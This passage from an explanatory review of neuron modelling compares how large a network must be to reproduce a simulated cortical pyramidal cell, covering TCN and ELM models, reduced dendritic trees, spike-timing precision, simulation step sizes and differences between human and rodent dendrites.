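The finding that the full cell needs seven layers and the cell without NMDA current needs only one depends heavily on the accuracy threshold. Spieler and colleagues give the study's threshold for a good enough fit as an AUC of 0.991. At 0.975, one layer would have been enough for the full cell. At 0.995, the one-layer network would have failed even for the cell without NMDA current, for which a TCN with four layers of 64 units scored 0.996. The cell with NMDA current is still harder to copy at comparable network sizes.

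AUC can also be insensitive to errors that matter for spike timing. Kim and colleagues predicted the output spikes of their CA1 cell from its subthreshold voltage, with and without the contribution of dendritic sodium channels. Including that contribution clearly improved precision (the share of predicted spikes that were real) and recall (the share of real spikes that were predicted). A score based on the receiver operating characteristic did not distinguish the two cases, because time bins without spikes dominate it.

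The layer 5 study had the same imbalance. Beniaguev and colleagues turned probabilities into spikes using a cutoff that wrongly marked 0.2 per cent of silent bins as spikes, which amounts to about two false alarms per second in a cell that fires once per second. Some of these would be real spikes predicted a millisecond or two early or late, so they also checked how closely the predicted and simulated spike trains lined up in time.

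Later work from the same group relies less on a single threshold. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) compares network accuracy for rat and human cells at every depth. The group's Functional Complexity Index goes further by fixing the network at three layers of 128 units and scoring how well it copies the neuron, according to Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*. Unlike depth, the score isn't limited to whole layers, but it still depends on the type of network.

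### Is one neuron worth a thousand units?

The popular figure of about 1,000 artificial neurons comes from multiplying the network's depth by its width. Seven layers of 128 units contain 896, while five layers contain 640 and eight contain 1,024. ELSC's *A deep network worth of computations hiding inside a single neuron* gives the equivalent as 600 to 900 "point neurons", and Quanta Magazine rounds it to 1,000. The number soon entered discussions of how much computation brains perform. In a forum post, *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, St Jules (2021) suggested that people who ignored the number would probably underestimate the computational power of animal brains relative to artificial networks.

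The comparison has some basis, because the same method needed only one unit for an integrate-and-fire neuron. But a unit in these networks has far more parameters than a point neuron. The unit that copied the integrate-and-fire neuron had a separate weight for each of 100 inputs at each of 80 delays, or 8,000 weights in all. The neuron needs only one weight per input, a time constant, a threshold and a reset. The network for the full cell has 10 million weights and 896 units, or about 11,000 weights per unit. The number of units is therefore a poor measure of the relative amount of computation, which depends on the number of weights and how often the network uses them. The network also takes several orders of magnitude less computation to run than the simulation it copies.

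Beniaguev and colleagues call their network's size an upper bound, because a much smaller network might reproduce the same cell and their training might have failed to find it. They searched only fully connected networks and TCNs, and released their data so that others could look for something more compact. London, one of the three researchers, told Quanta Magazine that they had tried many architectures and "mostly failed". The article also notes that a single layer might be enough if it had exponentially more units, though it would probably take far more data and time to train. If so, neither the number of layers nor the number of units is a fixed property of the cell.

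The upper bound applies to the simulated cell under the simulated inputs. In the same article, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay cautions that the study compares one model with another. A real neuron might well do things that Hay and colleagues' equations leave out. For example, the simulated excitatory synapses always had the same maximum conductance, whereas the strength of real synapses can change with use. Copying a living cell could therefore take a larger network than copying its simulation.

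Random inputs could also bias the estimate in either direction. They cover a wide range of activity, so the network must learn responses to many patterns that a real cell might never receive. If natural inputs kept the branches within a narrow range, as in Ujfalussy and colleagues' simulations, a simpler model might be accurate enough. But random spikes seldom activate a tight cluster of synapses in the right order. A cell whose partners target particular branches might use nonlinear responses that were rare in the training data.

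A neuron would be less flexible than even a deep network that copied it perfectly. Training can adjust every weight in a 1,000-unit network to suit a new task. In the neuron's version of that network, as Beniaguev and colleagues point out, learning at synapses would change only the weights of the input layer. The hidden layers represent the cell's membrane and branches, and their weights stay fixed.

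## Smaller models that fit the same neuron

The 10 million weights in Beniaguev and colleagues' network reflect how poorly a temporal convolutional network (TCN) suits a neuron as well as how complicated the neuron is. A TCN carries no state forward in time. To use a spike that arrived 80 milliseconds ago, it needs a weight for that input at that delay, and further weights for all the delays in between. A unit that decays slowly can do the same with one number. Suppose that it adds each input $x_t$ to its value $m$ and keeps a fraction $\kappa$ of that value from one millisecond to the next:

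$$m_t = \kappa\, m_{t-1} + x_t = x_t + \kappa\, x_{t-1} + \kappa^2 x_{t-2} + \dots$$

The single factor $\kappa$ produces an exponential filter of unlimited length. With a time constant of 25 milliseconds, $\kappa$ is 0.96, and a convolutional filter would have to cover about 100 milliseconds to leave out less than 2 per cent of the exponential. For 1,278 inputs, one such convolutional filter has 127,800 weights, while the decaying unit needs only 1,278 weights and a time constant.

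The TCN's behaviour fits this explanation. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) reports that the network's accuracy hardly depended on how its layers divided up the time window, as long as the whole network covered the same period.

### The ELM neuron

Spieler and colleagues built the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron around decaying units and presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. At each time step $\Delta t$, here one millisecond, it computes

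$$\begin{aligned}
s_t &= \kappa_s\, s_{t-1} + w_s\, x_t \\
\Delta m_t &= \tanh\big(\text{MLP}([\,s_t,\ \kappa_m m_{t-1}\,])\big) \\
m_t &= \kappa_m m_{t-1} + \lambda\,(1-\kappa_m)\,\Delta m_t \\
y_t &= w_y\, m_t
\end{aligned}$$

with $\kappa_s = e^{-\Delta t/\tau_s}$ and $\kappa_m = e^{-\Delta t/\tau_m}$. The products act separately on each synapse or memory unit, except in the last line, which is a weighted sum.

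In the first line, each synapse has a trace $s$ that jumps when a spike arrives and decays with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. The second line feeds the traces and the decayed memory $m$ into a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one hidden layer, which computes a candidate change to each memory unit. In the third line, each memory unit decays at its own learned rate and adds its share of the candidate change. The last line reads out the probability of a spike and the voltage at the soma.

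The factor $\lambda$ lets a unit respond quickly to new input while its memory decays slowly. A unit with a time constant of 25 milliseconds has $1-\kappa_m = 0.039$, so with $\lambda = 1$ new input could change it by at most 0.039 in a millisecond. Spieler and colleagues used $\lambda = 10$, which raises the limit to 0.39.

With 20 memory units and 40 hidden units, the model has about 53,000 trainable parameters, of which about 51,000 connect the 1,278 inputs to the hidden units. A variant called Branch-ELM removes most of these connections by summing neighbouring inputs into 45 "branches" and passing only those sums to the MLP. Each branch covers 100 consecutive synapses in the input list, where neighbours usually sit on the same dendrite. The branches overlap, so each input appears in three or four of them.

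Spieler and colleagues trained these models on Beniaguev and colleagues' simulated layer 5 cell and compared them with simpler and larger ones:

| Model | Trainable parameters | AUC for spikes |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire neuron | 1,280 | 0.912 |
| ELM, one memory unit, no hidden layer | 1,286 | 0.926 |
| Branch-ELM, 15 memory units | 5,329 | 0.9915 |
| Branch-ELM, 20 memory units | 8,104 | about 0.992 |
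| ELM, 20 memory units | about 53,000 | about 0.992 |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | about 266,000 | 0.991 |
| TCN | about 10 million | 0.991 |

The smallest successful model, the Branch-ELM, has nearly 1,900 times fewer parameters than the TCN. It has only about four times as many as the integrate-and-fire neuron, which already needs one weight per input, but it is much more accurate. In a cell that fires once per second, the fitted integrate-and-fire model ranks about 88 silent milliseconds as more likely to contain a spike than the millisecond that does, while the Branch-ELM ranks eight or nine that way. The integrate-and-fire figure may slightly understate that model's accuracy, since Spieler and colleagues suspect that their fitted version never reached its threshold.

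### What the fit depends on

Spieler and colleagues varied parts of the ELM neuron to see which ones it needs. Accuracy kept improving until the model had between 10 and 20 memory units, far more than the one or two variables of most simple neuron models. Removing the hidden layer or using a small $\lambda$ made the fit much worse. As a control, they also fitted the ELM neuron to an integrate-and-fire neuron, for which a single memory unit without a hidden layer was enough.

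The model did best when its memory units' time constants could reach at least 25 milliseconds, but giving every unit the same constant of about 25 milliseconds worked well enough. The NMDA conductance in the simulated cell decays more slowly, with a time constant of 70 milliseconds, so interactions through the MLP probably make the memory units' activity last longer than it would in any unit alone.

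Spieler and colleagues took the Branch-ELM's success to suggest that summation within a branch is close to linear. The model adds inputs linearly within each branch, but it then passes the totals through a nonlinear network, much as the two-layer model of the pyramidal neuron does. Adding a fixed nonlinearity to each branch made the fit slightly worse, but the random training inputs seldom activated a tight cluster of synapses, where linear summation should fail most clearly. Accuracy fell when the branches no longer followed the order of the synapses, so the grouping mattered.

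No particular model size marks a complete fit. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, trained a revised Branch-ELM in many sizes on the same data. Voltage error fell roughly as a power of the number of internal parameters over two orders of magnitude, although a logarithmic decline fitted almost equally well. The largest model, with 100 memory units, reached an AUC of 0.9938. They measured errors relative to this model's remaining error of 0.319 millivolts, so the curve shows the approach to their best fit, and a better model could still reach a lower error. The figure of 5,329 parameters depends on an AUC threshold of 0.991, as the TCN's seven layers did.

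### Long sequences

Spieler and colleagues also tested the ELM neuron on tasks unrelated to copying a cell. In one, an artificial cochlea turned two spoken digits into spikes on 700 channels, and the model had to output their sum. An ELM neuron with 186,000 parameters beat an LSTM with 956,000 at every time resolution. Its best accuracy was about 83 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for guessing.

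The Long Range Arena is a set of harder tests with long inputs. In its most difficult task, Pathfinder-X, a model receives an image one pixel at a time, over about 16,000 steps, and must decide whether a path connects two dots. The ELM neuron scored 77 per cent. An LSTM designed for long memory failed, as did the standard Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. S4 and Mega, two architectures built for long sequences, scored 88 and 98 per cent, but they used several layers and about six times as many parameters as the ELM neuron. The gap was wider in classifying small images, where the ELM neuron scored 50 per cent and S4 and Mega scored 87 and 90.

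These scores show that slow memory combined with nonlinear integration is useful for long sequences, but they are poor evidence about what a cortical neuron can learn. The model for these tasks had 150 memory units, with time constants of up to 20,000 steps on Pathfinder-X. Training adjusted all its internal weights by tracing errors back through time, which few neuroscientists think a cell can do.

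### Dendritic trees with fewer compartments

Another way to shrink the model is to keep the biophysical equations and remove most of the tree. Wybo, Jordan and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven reduction of dendritic morphologies with preserved dendro-somatic responses*, start by choosing $N$ places on the dendrites. They then calculate a matrix $Z$ whose entries give the voltage change at one place for a small steady current at another. The reduced model has one compartment at each place, with unknown leaks, couplings and channel conductances that together form a matrix $G$. It responds like the full neuron if

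$$Z\,G \approx I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The unknowns enter this equation linearly, so an ordinary least-squares fit finds the best values without the evolutionary search that detailed models need. Wybo and colleagues first fit the leaks and couplings with all the voltage-gated channels blocked. They then unblock one type of channel at a time and fit its conductance at several holding voltages.

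The number of compartments a model needs depends on the behaviour it has to reproduce. Eleven were enough to reproduce BAC firing in a layer 5 cell. When Wybo and colleagues removed the compartments along the apical trunk, leaving five, the model could still produce a calcium spike but no burst. For a layer 2/3 cell under random synaptic input, accuracy rose steeply as the model went from a point neuron to two compartments per 100 micrometres of basal dendrite, and levelled off at about three. At that density, a tree with a centimetre of dendrite would have 300 compartments, a much smaller reduction than in the layer 5 model.

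In another test, reduced models matched 97 per cent of the spikes of a full layer 5 cell model and 89 per cent of those of a full Purkinje cell model. Spikes counted as matching if they fell within 6 milliseconds of each other, a looser standard than the TCN's one-millisecond bins. The full models in this test had their active dendritic channels removed but kept clusters of NMDA synapses.

Removing a branch also means moving its synapses to the nearest remaining compartment. Wybo and colleagues derived a correction for a single synapse, which multiplies its strength by

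$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+\Delta z\,\bar g}$$

where $\bar g$ is the synapse's average conductance and $\Delta z$ is the difference in input resistance between its old and new positions. If $\Delta z$ is 200 megohms and $\bar g$ is 5 nanosiemens, the product is 1 and the synapse must be half as strong. The correction works only if $\Delta z$ times the fluctuations in conductance stays well below $1+\Delta z\,\bar g$. Steady background input can satisfy this condition. An NMDA spike violates it, because it comes from a sudden large rise in conductance, and a fixed correction to synaptic strength then fails. The size of an adequate tree therefore depends on the inputs as well as on the cell.

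Neuron_Reduce, a method described in *An efficient analytical reduction of detailed nonlinear neuron models*, goes further and collapses each whole dendrite attached to the soma into one cylinder, as Rall did. It preserves the effect of each synapse on the soma but lowers the input resistance at the synapse, so it misses highly local sodium spikes. *DendroTweaks, an interactive approach for unraveling dendritic dynamics* extends the method to intermediate levels of detail.

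### Fast copies of detailed simulations

Other recent work aims mainly at speed. Zanichelli and colleagues point to new simulators with automatic differentiation, which calculate how the output would change with each parameter, so researchers can fit biophysical models the way they train neural networks. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) combines a biophysical model with a neural network. One compartment represents the soma of a CA1 pyramidal cell, and a small network learns the current the dendrites would supply. The hybrid closely matched the detailed model's somatic voltage and ran up to 10 times faster.

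In *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale*, Ghafourpour, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one network for each of three types of human inhibitory neuron. Each network takes an injected current and a few electrical properties of the cell, and returns the whole voltage trace. The networks ran up to 3,640 times faster than the numerical solver on the same workstation, though with the help of a graphics processor. Their voltages differed from the simulated ones by 1.7 to 2.7 per cent, while the simulations differed from recordings of the real cells by 13 to 24 per cent, so matching the simulations more closely would do little to bring the networks closer to the real cells. The test used no synaptic input, so it does not show how well such a network would capture dendritic integration. *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026) covers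 two of the same cell types with a model that generates a range of possible responses to each current but runs more slowly.

Spikes are harder to reproduce than voltage. The simplified neuron in *Scalable Dendritic Modeling Advances Expressive and Robust Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2024), which has several separate branches, predicted a detailed cell's voltage when it was far below the firing threshold but failed close to the threshold. *BrainFuse* (2026) fitted models with two kinds of soma to a layer 5 cell. The model with a Hodgkin–Huxley soma, which has explicit ion channels, reproduced more of the spikes than the one with an integrate-and-fire soma and tended to time them correctly. A network that predicts spikes may therefore need some of its size to model the spike generator at the soma, which a neuron without dendrites would also have.

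### Upper and lower bounds

Beniaguev and colleagues set an upper bound of about 10 million parameters for modeling the simulated layer 5 cell. Within three years of the final TCN paper, that bound had fallen to 5,329. The number of layers also fell, from seven to one hidden layer, but the ELM neuron reuses that layer every millisecond, so repetition over time replaces some of the depth.

A model with few parameters can still require a lot of computation. The original simulation is fully specified by 22 fitted parameters, a set of standard channel equations and a tree of 639 segments, which about 2,000 numbers can describe (a length, a diameter and a parent for each segment). That is fewer numbers than the Branch-ELM needs, yet the simulation takes far more computation to run. The fall in the parameter count shows that the TCN's size came mostly from its architecture, but estimating computation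 requires counting operations separately.

A lower bound would have to rule out every smaller model, including untried ones. The failed fits show only that particular architectures with particular training fell short. Some weak bounds do follow from logic. For example, a cell that computes XOR needs more than one weighted sum and threshold.

A stronger result comes from Maass (1997), who found in *Networks of spiking neurons* a function that one spiking neuron can compute but that requires hundreds of hidden units in a network of sigmoid units. This is a true lower bound, but the neuron's advantage comes from the timing of spikes, not from dendrites. In *Noisy Spiking Neurons with Temporal Coding have more Computational Power*, Maass describes a closely related formal model as essentially a reformulation of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The bound also applies only to sigmoid networks,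 because a single unit of a different kind can compute the same function.

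## How finely time must be resolved

Beniaguev and colleagues required their network to place each spike in the right millisecond, and Spieler and colleagues required the same of their smaller models. A brain may not need that precision. A neuron might time its spikes to the millisecond while the cells that receive them respond only to its average firing rate. A simulation might also need steps far shorter than a millisecond to keep its numerical errors small, even if no neuron depends on timing that fine.

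### How repeatable spikes are

In *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, Mainen and Sejnowski (1995) tested how precisely a cortical neuron can time its spikes by repeatedly injecting the same current into its soma. They used slices of rat cortex and blocked the main synaptic receptors with drugs, so that most of the remaining variation would come from the spike generator.

When Mainen and Sejnowski applied a constant current to neurons, the timing of the first spike varied by only 0.62 milliseconds (one standard deviation) across trials. But small differences in the intervals between spikes added up, so the timing of the last spike in a 0.9-second pulse varied by 31 milliseconds. They then added random fluctuations that resembled synaptic input. When they replayed the same fluctuations on every trial, the spikes stayed aligned to the end. In the best recordings from each of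 ten cells, nearly all spikes fell into clusters with a standard deviation of less than a millisecond. Slower fluctuations gave less precise spike timing.

The difference comes from how steeply the voltage crosses the threshold. If noise shifts the voltage by $\sigma_V$, it shifts the time of the crossing by about

$$\sigma_t \approx \frac{\sigma_V}{|dV/dt|}$$

With 0.2 mV of noise, a voltage that rises by 0.1 mV per millisecond crosses the threshold with a timing uncertainty of 2 milliseconds. If it rises ten times as fast, the uncertainty is 0.2 milliseconds. A fluctuating current keeps producing steep rises, so the timing of each spike depends on the input rather than on when the previous spike occurred.

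Injecting current at the soma bypasses the synapses, which are much noisier. In a simulated neuron from CA3, another part of the hippocampus, *The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision* found that the random release of transmitter blurred spike times by 1 to 7 milliseconds, while the random opening of ion channels blurred them by at most 0.15 milliseconds. With all noise sources on, precision averaged about 3 milliseconds, ranging from 0.2 milliseconds for the steepest voltage changes to 10 for the slowest. Holt, Softky and colleagues (1996) give evidence that the spike generator is not noisy in living animals either. If so, the irregular firing of cortical cells mostly reflects their input, and the next question is whether that irregularity carries information to other neurons.

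### Whether other neurons use the timing

Hearing is the clearest case of a computation that needs time steps shorter than a millisecond. Sound takes about half a millisecond to travel 17 centimetres, roughly the width of a human head, so the delays between the ears for all possible directions would fit inside a single one-millisecond bin. A model with bins that wide would lose the delays that neurons in the bird brainstem must detect to locate sounds.

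Timing can also be precise in the cortex. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) reports recordings from mice that were feeling for objects with their whiskers. More than 70 per cent of the spikes came in periods of a few milliseconds after a touch. The number of spikes per touch also varied less than in a Poisson process, in which spikes occur at random at a given rate. Precise timing is therefore available to the next cells in the pathway, but these results do not show that those cells depend on it.

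Some temporal codes don't need such precision. *Information theoretic analysis of proprioceptive encoding during finger flexion*, a study of the monkey sensorimotor system, found that the irregularity of a cell's firing carried information about finger force or movement, often independently of the number of spikes. A model could preserve such a code by reproducing the statistics of the intervals between spikes, without matching the timing of any particular spike.

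*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) provides the best-known evidence against millisecond codes in the cortex. Based on recordings from the whisker area of the cortex in living rats, it estimates that one extra spike in a neuron produces about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it contacts. If each of those had the same effect, the next round would add nearly 800 spikes, and the one after that about 22,000. Inhibition and shared targets must limit this growth, but a tiny disturbance can still change the network's detailed firing pattern very quickly.

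London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes the membrane potential vary by 2.2 to 4.5 mV independently of the stimulus. By the formula above, a voltage rising at 1 mV per millisecond would then cross the threshold 2 to 5 milliseconds early or late. To keep the error below a millisecond, the voltage would have to rise faster than 2.2 to 4.5 mV per millisecond, which requires many inputs to arrive almost together. Such events were very rare in their recordings, so they concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates.

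The dispute is mainly about how rare these events are. The review *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* cites recordings from living animals in which the voltage changed little most of the time, apart from large, brief excursions that suggest coordinated input. Both observations could be right for different brain areas and states. Irregular firing does not settle the dispute, because a deterministic network can also produce it. The model neurons in *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* generate spikes without randomness, yet their spike trains look like independent Poisson processes.

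A newer experiment suggests that the effects of a few extra spikes carry some information. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, used light to trigger spikes in single cells of the visual cortex in awake mice, typically one to seven extra spikes within 132 milliseconds. About 15 per cent of the other recorded neurons fired more. A classifier could identify the stimulated cell from the activity of those other neurons about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 25 per cent by chance. The information vanished soon after the stimulation ended. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that neither tight synchrony nor repeated firing is strictly necessary for a cell to influence its neighbours. But they recorded only one image every 22 milliseconds, so they couldn't tell whether the exact timing of the extra spikes mattered.

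A rate code can also be fast. If 1,000 neurons each fire five spikes per second, they produce about 50 spikes every 10 milliseconds, give or take 7 if they fire independently. Cells receiving those spikes could detect a large change in rate within 10 milliseconds, although the timing of any one spike would hardly matter.

Sound localisation needs time resolution well below a millisecond, and some cortical responses to touch may need about a millisecond. For most cortical pyramidal cells, there is only weak evidence that they need resolution finer than several milliseconds.

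### Step size in simulations

A simulation can need very small time steps for a purely numerical reason. A simple program advances every neuron by a fixed step $h$ and records a spike at the end of the step if the voltage has passed the threshold. The spike can be late by up to $h$. The reset is late too, so the neuron starts charging up again later than it should.

Suppose one neuron should fire every 20.2 milliseconds and another every 20.8, so that they drift apart by 0.6 milliseconds per cycle. In a simulation with a one-millisecond time step, both fire every 21 milliseconds, and if they start together they stay synchronized indefinitely. This synchrony is an artifact of the time step. In a network, the error can grow, because neurons that fire together also send input to their targets at the same moment.

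Hansel, Mato and colleagues (1998), in *On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks*, showed that standard methods need very small steps to reproduce the synchrony of large networks correctly. Morrison, Straube and colleagues (2007), in *Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations*, repeated the test with 128 neurons that all excite one another. They measured synchrony as

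$$S = \frac{\text{variance over time of the average voltage}}{\text{average variance over time of the individual voltages}}$$

which is 1 if all the voltages move together and close to 0 if a large network fires asynchronously. With spikes tied to the grid, $S$ was still considerably wrong at a step of 0.03 milliseconds. A program that estimated the threshold crossing within each step got it right with a step of 0.25 milliseconds. To bring the error in synchrony down to about 1 per cent, the timing error of a single neuron had to be 0.01 milliseconds or less.

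The test network has no noise and its neurons are identical, so its synchrony can depend on differences that noise would mask in a living network. The result therefore doesn't imply that neurons need timing accurate to a hundredth of a millisecond.

The step size also depends heavily on the algorithm. Shelley and Tao (2001), in *Efficient and Accurate Time-Stepping Schemes for Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Networks*, showed that a late reset cancels the benefit of an otherwise more accurate method. They corrected the spike times and resets by interpolation, and compared the steps needed for six-digit accuracy:

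| Method | Step needed |
|---|---|
| First-order | 0.000001 ms |
| Second-order, with corrected resets | 0.01 ms |
| Fourth-order, with corrected resets | 0.5 ms |

Solving the same equations to the same accuracy can thus require time steps that differ by a factor of 500,000. Few biological questions require six digits of accuracy, but the comparison shows that a small time step in a simulation is poor evidence about how finely the brain resolves time.

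Working simulations often use much coarser steps. SpiNNaker, a computer designed to run spiking networks in real time, typically uses steps of one millisecond, according to *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network Simulation Software NEST*. If a model needs updates every 0.1 milliseconds, the machine can run it ten times slower than real time. *EvtSNN* reports that a step of one millisecond changed the firing pattern of simulated neurons compared with 0.01 milliseconds, but the voltages tended to converge again after a mismatch, and the overall pattern of spikes was usually similar.

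In some networks, no step size reproduces the individual spikes. Morrison and colleagues also simulated 12,800 neurons in a chaotic state, in which even a rounding error soon produces a completely different spike pattern. They call very small steps pointless there, as long as the larger-scale statistics are correct. Their rule of thumb is to resolve spike times about ten times more finely than the phenomenon of interest, so a step of one millisecond would suit anything that unfolds over 10 milliseconds or more. Step size affects estimates of the brain's computation because the computation needed for time steps rises in proportion to their number.

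### Slow currents in dendrites

Dendrites make the timing of some inputs less important. In the simulated layer 5 cell, AMPA conductance decays with a time constant of 3 milliseconds and NMDA conductance with a time constant of 70 milliseconds. An input that arrives 5 milliseconds earlier therefore leaves 81 per cent less AMPA conductance at a given later moment, but only 7 per cent less NMDA conductance. This fits the broad filters for tuft inputs in Beniaguev and colleagues' network.

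A model can therefore record the arrival times of tuft inputs more coarsely. But it must keep each input in memory for longer, because an NMDA input still has about a quarter of its conductance after 100 milliseconds.

Slow inputs can still produce precisely timed output. NMDA current might hold the soma a few millivolts below threshold, and a brief AMPA current could then set the exact time of the spike. Fast dendritic spikes may sharpen timing further. In 2003, Ariav, Polsky and Schiller reported that sodium spikes in the basal dendrites of CA1 cells give the cell's output submillisecond precision.

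In slices, dendrites detected coincidences on timescales from a few milliseconds, for sodium spikes in oblique branches and for BAC firing, to 40 milliseconds, for the NMDA-dependent boost between neighbouring sites. A model that recorded inputs only every 20 milliseconds would miss the sodium spikes and BAC firing but could keep much of the NMDA-dependent boost.

### What a score at one millisecond measures

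An AUC of 0.991 with one-millisecond bins doesn't necessarily mean that a network predicts spikes to the millisecond. Suppose a cell fires once per second, and a network's best guess is always 5 milliseconds too early or too late, with probabilities that fall off on either side. The network would rank about nine silent milliseconds above the one with the spike, which gives an AUC of about 0.991. The real network surely makes both small timing errors and larger mistakes, and the two can't be distinguished from the AUC alone.

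Other measures at this resolution can be too strict. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that if a predicted spike train were identical to the true one but shifted by a millisecond, none of its predictions would count as correct. Their plot of how the predicted and true trains lined up at different delays is less strict. For the integrate-and-fire neuron, it had a sharp peak at zero delay, with a half-width of about 10 milliseconds.

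A living cell given the same input repeatedly could not reliably reproduce its own spike times to within one millisecond. The simulated cell always responds to the same input in the same way, so its spikes can in principle be predicted perfectly. If a real cell's spike time varies by 3 milliseconds from trial to trial, as in the noisy CA3 model, the spike falls within the one-millisecond bin around its average time on only 13 per cent of trials. Some of the work of fitting the simulated cell more closely may therefore reproduce detail that noise would erase in a living cell.

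If a model had to predict only firing rates, errors of a few milliseconds in spike timing would hardly matter, and the model could leave out much of the spike generator's fine behaviour. A smaller network would probably be enough. The model would still need to represent the dendrites, though, because treating the branches separately improved predictions even of the firing rate in Poirazi, Brannon and Mel's simulated CA1 cell.

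A network trained to predict firing rates would still need memory, because NMDA currents from earlier inputs affect the average. One way to measure the effect of timing would be to retrain the networks to predict the expected number of spikes in windows of 10 and 100 milliseconds. If a one-layer network could then model the full layer 5 cell, most of the original network's seven layers would have been needed to predict when the spikes occur.

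## What distinguishes human cortical dendrites

Most of the cells described so far came from rats and mice. Human pyramidal neurons have larger dendritic trees, and some of their dendrites respond to current in ways that nobody has reported in the equivalent rodent cells. It is less clear whether this makes a human neuron a more powerful computer, because some of the measured differences seem to weaken the influence of distant dendrites.

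### Tissue from surgery

Researchers get living human neurons from epilepsy or brain tumour operations, in which surgeons also remove some cortex that looks healthy. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* explains that autopsies are in principle the only source of tissue without known disease, but that autopsy tissue is unsuitable for electrical recording. Researchers therefore cannot compare neurons from surgical patients with living neurons from healthy people.

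A patient's illness can affect the results. Yoon (2024), in *Geometrical determinant of nonlinear synaptic integration in human cortical pyramidal neurons*, recorded from 172 layer 2/3 cells from 22 patients, with a quarter of the cells coming from one person. Clinicians had judged all the tissue unaffected by disease, but the cells from epilepsy patients needed more current to fire than those from tumour patients, perhaps because many of the epilepsy patients had taken drugs that change how neurons behave. As a precaution, *Phylogenetic divergence of GABAB receptor signaling in neocortical networks over adult life*, which used tissue from 53 tumour patients, first analysed the 29 who had no seizures and had not taken a common epilepsy drug.

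Slicing also damages large cells. The apical dendrite of a human layer 5 cell can be 2 mm long, and some loss of these dendrites is unavoidable, according to *Diversity amongst human cortical pyramidal neurons revealed via their sag currents*.

### Longer trees

The dendrites of a human layer 2/3 pyramidal cell average 11.6 mm in total length, compared with 5.5 mm in rodents, according to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*. In CA3, the figures are 12.5 mm for humans and 7.5 mm for rats.

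Human neurons are larger than mouse neurons and also branch differently. *Of mice and men* (2025) compared the branching patterns of 235 human and 38 mouse cells from layers 2 and 3. The patterns still differed between the species after the researchers scaled all the cells to the same total size, and the human cells had denser dendrites around the soma.

### Isolated dendrites in layer 5

In *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons* (2018), Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues placed electrodes directly on the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells, up to 1.8 mm from the soma. They prepared slices of human and rat temporal cortex in the same way, and checked that a 25-minute trip in a cooler, like the human tissue's trip from the hospital, did not change the rat cells.

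| Measurement | Human | Rat |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which half of a steady voltage is lost on the way to the soma | 456 µm (16 recordings, 4 patients) | 453 µm (17 recordings, 9 rats) |
| Input resistance of the outer dendrite | 35.1 megohms (26 recordings, 7 patients) | 15.7 megohms (72 recordings, 19 rats) |
| Current through HCN channels in a small patch of outer dendrite | 4.6 picoamperes (34 patches, 2 patients) | 13.1 picoamperes (56 patches, 8 rats) |

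Voltage fades at about the same rate per micrometre in human and rat dendrites, but human dendrites are much longer. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues treated a site 1,256 µm from the soma in one human cell as comparable to a site 536 µm from the soma in a rat cell. If a steady voltage halved every 455 µm, 44 per cent of it would reach the soma from the rat site and 15 per cent from the human site.

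Dendritic spikes did not make up for this loss. In the rat cell, a spike at the distant site triggered a burst at the soma, while in the human cell it died out before reaching the soma. Human dendritic spikes were also narrower, and human somas rarely fired the fast bursts that most rat somas produced.

To find out whether human cells had different channels or were just more spread out, Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues electrically disconnected the two ends of rat cells. When they held the soma's voltage fixed so that it could not fire, the dendritic spikes became as narrow as human ones. When they held the dendrite's voltage fixed instead, the bursts at the soma disappeared. A simulated rat cell gave human-like results when they lengthened its apical dendrite and spread the same number of channels along it, but not when they added channels to keep the density constant. This agrees with the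 smaller current through human HCN channels, which are open at rest and leak charge.

Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues suggest that isolated dendrites could work in parallel, each transforming its own inputs before the soma combines them. But a dendrite with little influence on the soma also has little influence on the cell's output. The researchers leave open whether the isolation is useful or a problem the living brain must correct, for example through the pattern of synaptic inputs.

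The same laboratory later compared layer 5 cells from ten mammals, from the Etruscan shrew to humans. *Study finds a striking difference between neurons of humans and other mammals*, from MIT News, reports that across nine of the species, larger neurons had more channels per unit of membrane. Larger neurons are also packed less densely, so the number of channels in a given volume of cortex stayed about the same. Human neurons had far fewer channels than this pattern predicts. *One Disorder, Two Brains* puts the human conductance per volume of cortex at about a quarter of the expected value.

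Mark Harnett, who led the study, proposes that having fewer channels saves energy that the brain can use for synapses or spikes. This is a hypothesis, since the study measured HCN channels and two kinds of potassium channel, not energy use. The human tissue, unlike that of the other species, came from patients with epilepsy, which could have contributed to humans being the only exception to the rule.

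### Signal speed and membrane capacitance

In layer 2/3, some signals travel faster in human dendrites than in rat ones. Researchers put one electrode on the apical dendrite and another on the soma, about 150 µm away, and injected a current shaped like a synaptic input. The resulting signal travelled about a quarter faster in human cells, averaging 0.093 metres per second in 24 human cells and 0.074 in 24 rat cells. A review by Shapira and colleagues prints both speeds ten times too high. Spikes travelling back from the soma were 47 per cent faster in human dendrites.

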